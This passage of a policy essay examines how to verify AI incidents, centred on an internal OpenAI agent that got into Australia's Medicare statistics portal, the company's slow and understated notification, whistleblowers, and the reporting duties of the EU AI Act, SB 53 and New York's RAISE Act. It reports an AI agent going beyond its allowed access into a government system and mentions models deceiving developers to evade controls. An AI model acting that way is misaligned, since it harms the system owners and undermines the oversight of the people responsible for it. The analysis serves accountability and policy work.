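In the second incident, an internal OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal held totals, not patients' records. Services Australia, the agency that runs it, did not notice the intrusion and learned of it from OpenAI.

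Unusually good evidence is available on what happened next, because the minister responsible tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in the Australian parliament in November, at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the events, in Australian Eastern Standard Time:

- June 19: The agent gets into the portal at around 4 or 5am.
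- August 12: By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally, after reviewing old training and evaluation runs.
- September 10: OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia uses for tip-offs from the public.
- September 11: Services Australia sees the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- September 15: The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability.

The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. According to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), the government wasn't confident it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing with OpenAI on September 22. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach two days later.

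KBIA quotes Albanese as dating the breach to July 18, but this is almost certainly a mistake, because OpenAI dates it to June and Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives June 18. The delay was 83 days in either country's time, not 84. The 84-day figure seems to run from the US date of the breach, June 18, to the Australian date of the email, September 10.

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". That is a fair reason to delay a full account, but not to wait four weeks before telling Services Australia that its portal might be open to intruders. Even an unconfirmed warning would have let the agency close the portal.

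OpenAI also told the agency something different from what it later told the public. In its September 10 email, which ABC News obtained, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. In its September 28 statement, as relayed by IT-Online, it included credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in those 18 days, but without the leaked email nobody outside could have known that the first warning understated the problem.

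In that later statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the intrusion and for its response. The list of four affected agencies still depends on OpenAI's own review. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that when Albanese announced the breach, he could say only that three other websites might have been affected. He also wanted to know why the government's systems had failed to detect the breach.

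### Notification delay as an indicator

The dates make it possible to compare the two incidents:

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| From the event to OpenAI's detection | 8 days | Up to 54 days |
| From detection to telling the victim | 1 day | At least 29 days |
| From the event to telling the victim | 9 days | 83 days |
| From the event to the first public announcement | 5 days, by Hugging Face | 97 days, by the prime minister |

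The delay between an event and the developer's warning to the victim would be a useful indicator, because outsiders can check it without the developer's records. The victim's logs usually show when the event happened, and its inbox shows when the warning arrived. Only the detection date has to come from the developer.

But an indicator based only on average delay would discourage developers from looking for old incidents. The 83-day delay would count against OpenAI only because it went back through its old runs. If it hadn't, Services Australia might never have found out, and OpenAI's average would be much lower. A fairer indicator would measure the time to detection separately from the time between detection and warning, and apply a stricter standard to the second. A long time to detection can mean that the developer has started looking harder, but once it knows who the victim is, it has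 little excuse for waiting weeks to warn them.

Developers could also game the indicator by sending a vague email to any address they can find. The clock should stop only when the developer has reached somebody able to act on the warning, or has documented attempts to do so by both phone and email. Under this rule, OpenAI's message to the tip-off address would not have stopped the clock on September 10. Services Australia would bear some of the blame for the extra day and a half, since it checked that inbox only once a day.

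The indicator covers only the incidents that somebody found, so the figures need to appear beside an estimate of the detection rate. If there are only two or three incidents a year, an average would be fairly meaningless, so a regulator could publish all the dates for each incident instead.

### Whistleblowers

Employees may be the only people outside management who can report a decision to ignore an alert, since victims and testers cannot see it. For example, a whistleblower said that OpenAI had planned the launch party for GPT-4o before finishing its safety tests, a detail that would not appear in a system card.

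A whistleblower usually sees only part of the company. Suppose an engineer reports that someone switched off the monitor on her project for a weekend. She may be right but not know that a second monitor covered the same agents. Her account is strong evidence that the first monitor was off, but it only weakly supports the conclusion that the agents were unmonitored.

Documents from a whistleblower let readers judge the company's own words as well as the employee's memory. When Frances Haugen left Facebook in 2021, she took copies of thousands of pages of internal research and gave them to regulators and journalists. But whistleblowers choose what to copy, and may leave out documents that weaken their case. An investigator should ask what other documents exist and look for a second person with firsthand knowledge of the event.

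The absence of whistleblowers says little. If ten employees know about a concealed incident and each independently has a 5% chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

If only two employees know about an incident, the chance that at least one of them will report it is about 10%. Small groups handle the most serious incidents, so those incidents are the least likely to produce a whistleblower.

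The dismissals at OpenAI may have lowered the 5% there, but legal protection can raise it. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, in effect since January 2026, bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of the law. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections mainly cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on an ordinary product team who found the same problem might have to rely on more general laws.

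### What the law can compel

As of December 2026, a few laws give public authorities information about frontier AI whether or not the developer wants to share it:

| Law | Who can obtain information | Maximum penalty for false statements | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to test it | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Trade secrets and source code, which officials must protect |
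| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports, and the attorney general enforces the law | $1 million per violation | Incident reports, and redacted trade secrets or security details |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports, and the attorney general enforces the law | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Redactions similar to California's |

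The Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models, including for incomplete or misleading answers. Its power to test a model matters most for verification, because requesting documents yields only what the developer wrote, however large the fine for lying. But the AI Act's duties generally begin when a company puts a model on the European market, so it is less clear how far the Commission's powers extend to a model used only internally, like the one that got into the Medicare portal.

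SB 53 relies on developers' own reports. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, which gives it some view of unreleased systems. When a developer redacts a document that it must publish, it has to describe and justify the redaction as far as its reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the full text for five years so that a later investigator can check what it removed.

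OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare intrusion, but the delay may not have broken SB 53. Most of the law's categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, and the intrusion caused none of these. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could disagree about whether either of the 2026 incidents qualifies. Even if one did, the report would go to California, not to the victim.

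New York sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A developer that takes four weeks to validate the facts could argue that the 72 hours began only when it finished. An outsider would need the dates of the developer's internal messages to show otherwise.

Laws that are not specific to AI can also produce evidence. Hugging Face reported the July attack to the police before anyone knew who was behind it, and Australia's inquiry is considering whether OpenAI committed a crime. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that policymakers should think first about enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion. A criminal investigation could obtain internal messages that no AI law requires a developer to hand over. Parliaments can also demand answers. Pearlman (2026) reports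 in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, appeared before an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6, but Altman did not.

All of these routes work best after something has gone wrong and somebody has noticed. Compulsory audits could provide evidence before then. California passed laws on AI auditing in 2026, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. How independent such audits are depends largely on who picks and pays the auditor, as it did for Gujarat's factories.
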